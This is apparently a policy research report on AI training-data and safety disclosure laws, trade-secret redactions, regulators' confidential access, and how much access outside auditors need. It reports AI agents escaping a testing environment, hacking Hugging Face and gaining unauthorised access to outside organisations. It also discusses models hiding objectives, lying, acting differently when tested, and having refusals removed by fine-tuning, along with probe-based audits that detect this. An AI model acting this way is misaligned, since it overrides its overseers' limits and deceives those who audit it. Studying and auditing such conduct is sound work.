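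*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the most helpful precedent for companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies, but the judges who agreed on that result gave different reasons. The lead opinion applied the *Penn Central* balancing test, while Judge Bruce Selya thought that disclosing a trade secret should count as a per se taking, because a secret's value comes from the right to exclude others. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by xAI in a related Supreme Court case, cites the decision as evidence that even a heavily regulated industry can keep its secrets.

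Publication matters so much in these cases because it permanently destroys the trade secret. A company that gives its recipe to a regulator in confidence loses little, because competitors still don't know it. A requirement to report confidentially is therefore much harder to challenge as a taking than a requirement to publish, even if both cover the same information.

Judges disagree about whether a state can require a company to publish information as a condition of selling there. In *Stolfi*, the drug industry challenged an Oregon law that lets the state publish a company's trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The trial judge distinguished *Monsanto*, where the company had received a licence in exchange for its data, because he thought the drug companies received nothing for theirs. Judge Koh, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,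 reversed him. She held that the opportunity to sell a highly regulated product in Oregon was itself a benefit, and that a company could give up that market if it valued its secrets more.

### xAI's property claim

xAI argued that its choice and combination of datasets are trade secrets, and that AB 2013 would destroy their value under either test. It also argued that it had no reason to expect such a law, since the bill came to its attention only after it had been operating for a year. California replied that the law does not require developers to disclose trade secrets at all, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). It added that an AI company should have expected more regulation even though the technology was new.

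Much of this dispute is about how detailed the disclosures must be. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) gave the example of a developer that has invented a better rule for filtering data, which could say that it filters its data but keep the rule secret. Hattingh knew of no case of anyone winning a per se claim over trade secrets, and thought that a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's would rarely contain a trade secret.

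Bernal rejected the claim for a similar reason. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI's complaint too abstract. Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter competitively, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

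xAI could repair this weakness. Courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so the company doesn't have to reveal its methods to competitors in order to prove that they are secret. Its strongest case probably concerns older models. A developer can avoid future duties by leaving California, but, as Hattingh noted, it cannot now undo the release of a model in 2023. On the other hand, the law before AB 2013 resembled the period before 1972 in *Monsanto*, when companies had no express promise that the government would leave their information private.

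xAI's publications in Europe also weaken its trade-secret claim. By August 2026 it had published a summary for Grok under the EU AI Act, which included a broad size range for its text data. Information published in Europe can no longer be a trade secret in California. But the EU summary was vague, so xAI can still argue that AB 2013 requires it to disclose more.

### Does the law force a company to speak?

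The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. Whether a challenge to a disclosure law succeeds often depends on which of three tests the court chooses.

| Test | What the state must show | Position in *xAI v. Bonta* |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it | xAI's preferred test |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The test Bernal applied |
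| A lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985) | The required facts are uncontroversial, and the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome | California's preferred test on appeal |

The two easier tests apply to commercial speech, which the Supreme Court has often defined as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, as an advertisement does. xAI argues that a description of training data proposes no transaction, and that the rules for commercial speech do not apply when a company is not speaking. In its Supreme Court brief, it warned that a looser definition would let states demand anything that might interest a shopper, such as how Rolex decides who may buy a particular watch. California says AB 2013 gives consumers facts for comparing products, which it calls "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate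 court* (2026).

California relies on Koh's decision in *Stolfi*, which concerned an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report on large price increases and explain them. Koh held that economic information about a particular drug on the market was commercial speech, even though the companies were not advertising, and that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting on this point, would have struck down the requirement that companies explain their pricing but upheld the duties to report facts such as a drug's price, time on the market and sales revenue.

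Bernal followed *Stolfi* and treated AB 2013 as a direct disclosure requirement, because developers must address the public themselves instead of reporting to an agency. Such a law normally faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech. He found that AB 2013 probably did, since information about training data could help people choose between models. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

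He chose intermediate scrutiny over the other easier test, the *Zauderer* standard, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He did write that he might be inclined to find that AB 2013 met that standard. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data, but still found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim. The company may yet prove that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that a narrower law could have achieved California's aim.

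xAI also argued that California wanted to influence its models' political views. As evidence it quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and Bernal gave it little weight because it appeared neither in the statute nor in any legislator's statement. The episode shows a risk in building a broad coalition. Groups that support a disclosure law for their own reasons help it to pass, but an opponent can later cite those reasons as the law's real purpose.

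### Is "high-level summary" too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not give people fair notice of what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. xAI pointed out that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI said, for example, that it could not tell whether it could simply name "the Internet" as a source or had to list the Library of Congress and the websites of individual courts. It also objected that developers cannot know when they have disclosed enough, because the law introduces its list of topics with "but not limited to".

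California replied that the statute gave sufficient guidance, and Bernal found that it probably did. The statute lists twelve topics that a high-level summary should cover, and Ninth Circuit precedent allows a statute to give an incomplete list of factors, or none. He also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. Some of xAI's other questions were hypothetical. For example, it asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers, but did not allege that it had any such systems.

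These answers don't settle xAI's question about the Internet, because a developer could read the ruling and still not know whether to name ten sources or ten thousand. xAI's arguments are also in some tension. Its vagueness claim depends on nobody being able to tell how much detail the law requires, while its property claim depends on the law requiring enough to expose secrets. A company can argue both in the alternative, and California has the same difficulty in reverse.

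### What the March ruling left undecided

To win a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed. Bernal decided only that it had not done so on the available evidence. He did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional, that xAI's datasets contain no trade secrets, or that any company's published summary complies. He also left open whether the statute's terms "training" and "development" cover the same data. He did find that xAI had standing to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

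California's best defence against the property claim is that a high-level summary reveals little. Sokhansanj made the related point in January that if the attorney general accepted the general summaries OpenAI and Anthropic had posted, xAI would struggle to show that compliance exposes anything valuable. But this defence makes the speech claim harder to answer, because California needs to show that the summaries are useful to consumers, and that is more difficult the less they contain.

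The xAI lawsuit may weaken AB 2013 even if xAI loses. If the state defends the law by arguing that it requires little detail, it will have a harder time demanding more detail from another company later. There is no direct evidence that the lawsuit has affected enforcement in California, but Oregon's experience suggests that it could. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. According to the industry's trade association, the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon could publish this information when the public interest required it, but had never done so. When a judge asked whether the litigation in Oregon had influenced the state's decisions not to publish, the state's lawyer replied that it was "possible".

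### The appeals

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court until the Ninth Circuit rules. The duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but a ruling could establish which free-speech test applies.

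Several groups support California. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that provide accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In a separate brief more focused on safety, a group of AI researchers and two AI policy organisations warned that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has already seen the questions used to test it (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026).

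The Supreme Court could overturn the precedent on which Bernal relied. The drug industry has asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Three weeks after losing in March, xAI filed a brief supporting that request. On 22 June, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026), written for a legal foundation that supports the drugmakers, argues that Oregon's law does the same harm as corporate espionage. If the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of commercial speech, California would probably have to defend AB 2013 under strict scrutiny.

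### What follows for safety laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are better protected against property claims because both let developers withhold trade secrets from published documents. Hattingh also thought preventing mass deaths and billion-dollar damage was a clearer public interest than helping consumers compare chatbots, which would strengthen the states' position under the *Penn Central* test.

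A trade-secret exception does not resolve a free-speech claim, because a company can object to publishing a statement that contains no secrets. For this reason, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says a broad ruling for xAI could threaten safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits than California wants. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting the state, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". He still expected the courts to favour California.

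The Supreme Court has suggested that health and safety warnings may be entitled to more lenient treatment under the speech tests because of their long history, which xAI acknowledged in a footnote to its brief. But safety laws are at a disadvantage when they require more than facts. A safety framework must explain how the developer judges danger and which safeguards it considers adequate, which looks more like the pricing explanations that Bea would have struck down than like a sales figure. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the court held that this did not exempt them from scrutiny.

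Requiring confidential reports is therefore safer from legal challenge than requiring public disclosure, though this is clearer for property claims than for speech claims. In *Stolfi*, Koh saw "several compelling reasons" to treat required reports to the government more leniently than required public statements. Two other appeals courts had already done so for tax and securities filings. Koh also cited a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made fundraisers tell potential donors how much money reached the charity. The Court suggested that the state could instead collect the figures and publish them itself.

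If courts adopt this reasoning, the same safety information could receive different protection depending on who publishes it. Developers send SB 53's summaries of internal-use risks to a state agency, as with typical government reports. But developers must publish their safety frameworks, transparency reports and AB 2013 summaries themselves, so those requirements are more vulnerable to a speech claim. Having a regulator publish the documents instead would reduce this risk, but a company could still bring a property claim if they contained trade secrets.

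### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

All three companies published summaries under AB 2013 around the time it took effect. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and sorts their data into a few broad groups: publicly available material, content from partners, contributions by users and human trainers, and AI-generated data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. It does not identify which sources went into which model.

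xAI posted its summary the day after filing its lawsuit, and described it as a high-level disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. It too uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj described both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as general, and OpenAI's as "particularly so".

An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings would learn little from such documents. Popular AI suggests that a summary may provide a source and a collection period to investigate, but notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. (A separate Californian bill, AB 412, would give copyright owners a more direct way to ask.)

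Orr's criticism that a list of contents does not explain a developer's choices applies here too, although the text of AB 2013 partly addresses it. Unlike the EU's template, the law requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. From these explanations, a safety evaluator could learn whether a developer had removed material on pathogens or added hacking exercises. But a developer can also write that it filters data to improve quality and safety, which is true of almost every developer and does not explain its particular choices.

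Hattingh made the best case for general disclosure, arguing that the public can't always know in advance which facts will matter. An ingredient list becomes more valuable when scientists discover that one of the ingredients is toxic. Likewise, if researchers find that someone has planted harmful instructions in a widely used dataset, a record of which developers used it would show which models to check. Collection dates can help too, because a model is less likely to have memorised the answers to a safety test if its developer stopped collecting data before the test appeared online.

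These benefits require facts that someone can check. Readers can't tell from "public internet data" which models used a compromised dataset, or from OpenAI's starting date of around 2018 whether a particular model was trained on a test published in 2025. The same companies gave somewhat better answers on the EU's more specific form. OpenAI, for example, named models that had generated some of its synthetic data, whereas AB 2013 requires companies to disclose only whether a system uses any.

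## How much do trade-secret exceptions let companies leave out of published safety documents?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, unlike AB 2013, let developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, also allows this. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code. Under all three texts, the developer decides what to remove, and they differ mainly in who else may see the removed material.

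Trade-secret exceptions explain only part of what is missing from published safety documents. A developer needs an exception only for information the law would otherwise require it to publish, and before passing SB 53, California's legislators greatly reduced the amount of detail it requires.

### What each text allows

California's enacted law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must keep the removed information for five years. It must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer can therefore give a vaguer explanation if a full one would reveal the secret.

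SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, so a company can't remove a test result just because it is embarrassing. The permission also covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it doesn't let developers redact the reports they must send to the state.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or confidential or legally controlled information, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. Developers had to keep the full protocol for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards, and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Either office could ask for the full text, and the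 developer could then withhold only what federal law required. The developer did not have to give the public a reason for a redaction.

The 2026 rewrite replaced those grounds with California's, as the law firm Davis Polk describes them. Privacy is no longer a separate ground, but developers can still remove personal information where a privacy law requires it. The rewrite also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could perhaps use that power to demand full versions of the documents. The wording most likely changed because Governor Hochul wanted to match California.

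The EU's code lets companies leave more out of what they publish than out of what they give the regulator. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would make the companies' safeguards less effective.

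| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, confidential or legally controlled information | As in California | Commercial sensitivity, effectiveness of safeguards |
| Published reason | Yes, as far as secrecy permits | No | Apparently as in California | No |
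| Full version kept | Five years | Deployment plus five years | Apparently as in California | At least ten years after release |
| Regulator's access to full version | No express right | On request | May depend on new rules | Automatic |

California therefore requires companies to disclose more to the public than the EU does, but less to government officials. No state official approves a redaction before publication. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a court could then decide whether a redaction was necessary. But SB 53 gives him no express right to see the redacted text before suing, so he would have to rely on his general investigative powers, such as subpoenas. SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, would have let him request unredacted copies, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025.

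In the EU, the AI Office can compare a company's public summary with the full safety document. It may still struggle to get more published, because a company that signed the code of practice can reply that the code did not require publication.

### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, included the redaction clause before the amendments that satisfied some of the bill's opponents. In July 2025 he described the bill as requiring companies to publish their safety protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", which is direct evidence that commercial secrecy was a reason for the clause.

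Industry groups wanted a wider exception. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to extend redactions to "other confidential or proprietary information". Chamber of Progress objected to the duty to justify redactions, saying it could "inadvertently expose business-sensitive strategies or vulnerabilities". Three of the trade associations still objected to that duty in September. Legislators refused both requests, and the enacted law has the same grounds for redaction as the July version.

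Instead, they made concessions on the contents of the documents. The table compares the July bill, including the amendments the Assembly committee proposed on 16 July, with the 5 September version.

| Subject | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes tests, thresholds and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the tests | Stated in the framework | Not required |
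| Risk assessments for a new model | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Decision to release the model | Reasoning, process and limitations of the assessments | Only a general approach, in the framework |
| Outside assessors | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries |
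| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, security, safety, other laws | Unchanged |

Legislators very probably dropped the phrase "specific detail" because industry opposed it. The coalition had criticized the phrase in July. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed simpler disclosure requirements among the concessions to opponents, and the three associations thanked legislators for reducing the level of detail.

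It is harder to say how much trade secrecy contributed. In its July letter, the coalition argued mainly that detailed protocols would help attackers and tie developers to outdated methods. Chamber of Progress complained that detailed transparency reports would erode a company's "competitive edge", but it also raised security and the burden on developers. All of these concerns supported the same amendment, and the legislature didn't say which one had persuaded it.

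### Why the audit disappeared

SB 1047 would have required independent audits. The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025 did not require them, but the committee persuaded Wiener to add an annual audit. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials they had produced to comply with the law, along with anything else it reasonably needed. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary exempt from public-records requests.

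The committee argued that companies should not be expected to assess themselves honestly without supervision, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. It also relied on the governor's expert group, which had recommended independent assessments and pointed out that energy companies had withheld their early research on climate harms. The main difficulty was a shortage of qualified auditors and agreed standards, so the committee chose 2030 to give the market time to develop.

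By 5 September the bill no longer included the audit. The committee listed its removal first among the changes made to address opposition concerns, but gave no specific reason for it. The industry letters don't explain the removal either, because those the committee printed in July and the one it printed in September were all about versions of the bill without an audit.

The drafts show that legislators dropped the audit duty, and the committee's list is good evidence that they did it to reduce opposition. There is no direct evidence that trade secrecy was the reason. Companies worried about secrecy had a motive to object, because an auditor with full access would have seen their secrets, but the cost, the shortage of auditors and the risk of a second veto are also plausible explanations.

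Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required outside audits, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists annual audits among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, along with a mandatory shutdown capability and penalties tied to the cost of training. Audits had therefore plausibly become a political liability in California, regardless of any secrets an auditor might have seen.

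### Black boxes and vague sentences

The final version of SB 53 makes it much easier for companies to write vaguely. Readers can't tell from vague writing that something is missing, the way they can from a redaction.

Suppose that a developer tests whether its model helps beginners to produce a virus in a laboratory exercise. It adds stronger safeguards once beginners using the model can complete 30 percent of the steps. It could describe this rule in its framework in three ways:

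- "We add safeguards when beginners complete 30 percent of the steps in our virus exercise."
- "We add safeguards when beginners complete [redacted] percent of the steps in our virus exercise. We removed the figure to protect public safety."
- "We use a range of quantitative and qualitative indicators to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards."

A reader of the redacted sentence knows that the company has a numerical threshold, what it measures and why the number is missing. The company must keep the number for five years, and a court could later decide whether hiding it was necessary. The vague sentence doesn't show whether a threshold exists. Because the company hasn't redacted anything, it doesn't have to give a reason or keep an unredacted version.

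The July text required developers to describe their thresholds in specific detail, so the vague sentence would probably have broken the law. A company that wanted to hide the number would have had to use the redaction clause. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds". The vague sentence may well satisfy that, so the company has less need to redact.

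Besides protecting secrets, vague wording lowers a company's legal risk, because SB 53 also penalises large developers that depart from their own frameworks. A company that publishes a threshold of 30 percent breaks its framework if it ignores a result of 35 percent, while a promise to consider a range of indicators is much harder to break. The trade coalition made a related argument in July, saying that a published protocol should not bind a developer to one safeguard after a better one becomes available. That is a fair objection to rigid commitments, although SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

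The law restrains vague writing in one way. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could apply to a company that described its testing as thorough after seeing results that suggested otherwise, but it would rarely apply to one that was merely unspecific.

The abandoned audit would have helped more. The auditor would have had to check whether a developer had followed its protocol and report any part that was not "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". This was the bill's only regular check on vagueness. Legislators removed both the audit and the demand for specific detail, which left the duty to explain redactions as the main formal protection against secrecy. A company can avoid that duty by never writing the detail into the public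 document.

For the same reason, the number of redactions in published frameworks would be a poor measure of how much companies withhold. A framework with twenty redactions might reveal more than one with none. Anthropic's answer about filtering in its EU training-data summary, for instance, is vague but contains no redactions. California doesn't collect such a count anyway, because its AI developers redact their own documents and don't have to report the number to anyone. Oregon's drug companies, by contrast, submit their trade-secret claims to the state.

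### The case for letting developers remove details

Publishing some details would help attackers. The trade coalition compared publishing a full account of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting a plan of its cameras, its guards' procedures and the times when it empties the vault. The comparison fits model weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Publishing a detailed account of the defences could therefore undo most of the safeguards described elsewhere in the framework. Publishing the exact questions in a safety test could also spoil the test, because later models might train on them.

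Governor Newsom's experts wrote that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should take care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" and first warn those who can fix them. The trade associations quoted this passage to back their own position. It supports redacting a known weakness in a filter, but not hiding the fact that the developer tested the filter and found it inadequate.

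The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker for safety methods than for most trade secrets. The public loses little if a company keeps a cheaper training method secret and rivals have to invent their own, but it gains if rivals can copy a better way to detect dangerous requests. However, a company that cannot profit from a safeguard may spend less on developing the next one. How much less is uncertain, because companies also have legal and reputational reasons to invest in safety.

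Redaction clauses can also improve documents, because a company that is allowed to black out one number can publish the rest of the paragraph without revealing it. Without that option, its lawyers would probably delete the paragraph or replace it with one that reveals nothing sensitive, and the company would have a stronger basis for a lawsuit like xAI's.

None of these arguments is a good reason to keep the information from a regulator that can protect it. Information usually remains a trade secret after a company reports it confidentially, and attackers can't learn anything from a document they can't get. The three trade associations replied that officials might not be able to protect the information. In September they warned that California's Office of Emergency Services would have to guard the reports on internal use against criminals and foreign adversaries, and that if it failed, the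 requirement could "make us less safe".

### What regulators receive in confidence

California responded to that concern by strictly limiting access. The Office of Emergency Services may show reports on internal use only to staff with a specific need to know. The public-records exemption for those reports also covers reports of critical safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The annual public report on incidents must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

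These protections seem stronger than necessary for the information they cover. An incident report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. For internal risks, a developer sends the state only a summary of each assessment. The state learns about some events and risks that the public doesn't, but it may not learn enough to check a developer's conclusions. Outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether officials questioned a report or acted on it.

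The AI Office receives much more than companies publish. Providers submit their frameworks, model reports and serious-incident reports through EU SEND, which the European Commission describes as a secure platform. The Commission can also demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act, so a provider may later have to supply what it left out of its submission.

Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Dataconomy, a technology news site, adds that the authorities must justify their requests legally and handle the answers securely. Article 78 does not give a provider the right to refuse a request because the answer contains a trade secret. Its protection of trade secrets also has exceptions, taken from the EU's trade-secrets directive, which allows disclosure in some cases to expose wrongdoing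 or exercise freedom of expression.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. California's frameworks cover some of the same topics, but a developer can describe its approach in general terms. The AI Office can keep asking until it gets a specific answer. If a company ignores a request,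 the Commission can issue another and then impose a fine.

Copyright was also a large part of this first round. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that it had contacted those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also counted more than 30 companies, but described the requests as covering safety, security and training. It is unclear from the two reports how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

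The public knows what these requests were about mainly because Virkkunen and a spokesman told journalists. In August she would not name the companies that had received requests, but she said some others had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The lack of a request therefore does not show that the AI Office had no concerns about a company. The Commission has described such informal talks as its preferred first step, and they leave even less of a public record than formal requests.

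In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed two incidents in the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had already seen documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient.

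If that account is right, it is the best available evidence that the confidential channel can obtain information that companies don't disclose voluntarily, though it doesn't show that they had used trade secrecy to withhold it. The requests may also have legal limits, since experts quoted by Euronews disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was still pursuing both companies in late November. The public has no right to see the companies' answers.

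## How far do secrecy claims limit what outside auditors can see?

After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let one group of outsiders investigate. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent six days at the company's offices. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers could pursue only seven questions that the two sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

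OpenAI was free to set such terms in California, where legislators had dropped the audit requirement from SB 53. A company in this position can limit both what the auditor sees and what the auditor publishes. Limits on what the auditor sees matter more for some safety questions than for others.

### What each level of access can show

An auditor with black-box access sends prompts to a model and reads its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API). The auditor can test whether the model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or whether a known trick gets past its refusals. These tests can't prove that the model lacks an ability, because a model that has the ability may refuse to use it or may answer differently when it detects a test.

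Even black-box access exposes some secrets. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which outsiders used an API to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation. In one such study, published in 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

The next level of access lets auditors read hidden reasoning and fine-tune the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary. An auditor who reads the original may find remarks that the session looks like a test, or a plan to mislead the user, although written reasoning does not always accurately show how a model reached its answer. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, lets an auditor measure how easily someone could remove the model's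 refusals and what the model can do without them.

Rivals could train their own models on a model's hidden reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for concealing that reasoning. Letting auditors fine-tune a model through the company's own interface reveals less than showing them the reasoning, but it produces a less safe version of the model that the company has to contain.

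White-box access covers a model's weights and its activations, the numbers each layer calculates while producing an answer. It helps most when the model's answers may be misleading. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. In another study, though, lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than those that didn't.

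A model's weights are the most valuable secret, but an auditor doesn't need a copy of them. The company can run the auditor's code on its own computers and return the measurements.

Auditors can learn things from company documents and staff that no test of a model can show, such as whether managers followed their own safety framework or why they released a model despite a worrying result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and that they interview employees. Such access can reveal a company's research plans and the personal data of its customers and staff.

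### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Companies and auditors usually argue about the level of access. Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor with less access could make up for it with more data or computing power. For the auditor, they used a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out an audit, and gave it different combinations of access, data and computing power.

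The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next level added a numerical score showing how strongly the model favoured its answer, and later levels added hidden layers, starting with those closest to the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points.

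They tested three kinds of audit:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 percent of loan applications from one group and 45 percent from another, the gap is 0.15.
- **Manipulation.** A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a similar input that led to the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, which made the swap hard to notice. The probe had to detect it.
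- **Lying.** Four large language models judged whether statements were true, under hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

For the fairness task, the researchers measured the average error in the estimated gap. For the other two tasks, they used the probability that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

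| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |
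| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest probes | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

### When more data can replace deeper access

In the fairness audit, an auditor could largely make up for limited access with more queries and a larger probe. A fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from those outputs alone. A company that refuses to open its model therefore hardly limits this kind of audit if it allows enough queries.

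For lie detection, more data only partly made up for missing access to a model's hidden layers. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while those given one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.92. Probes given both one layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98. The results varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the one model for which more data could replace the missing layers.

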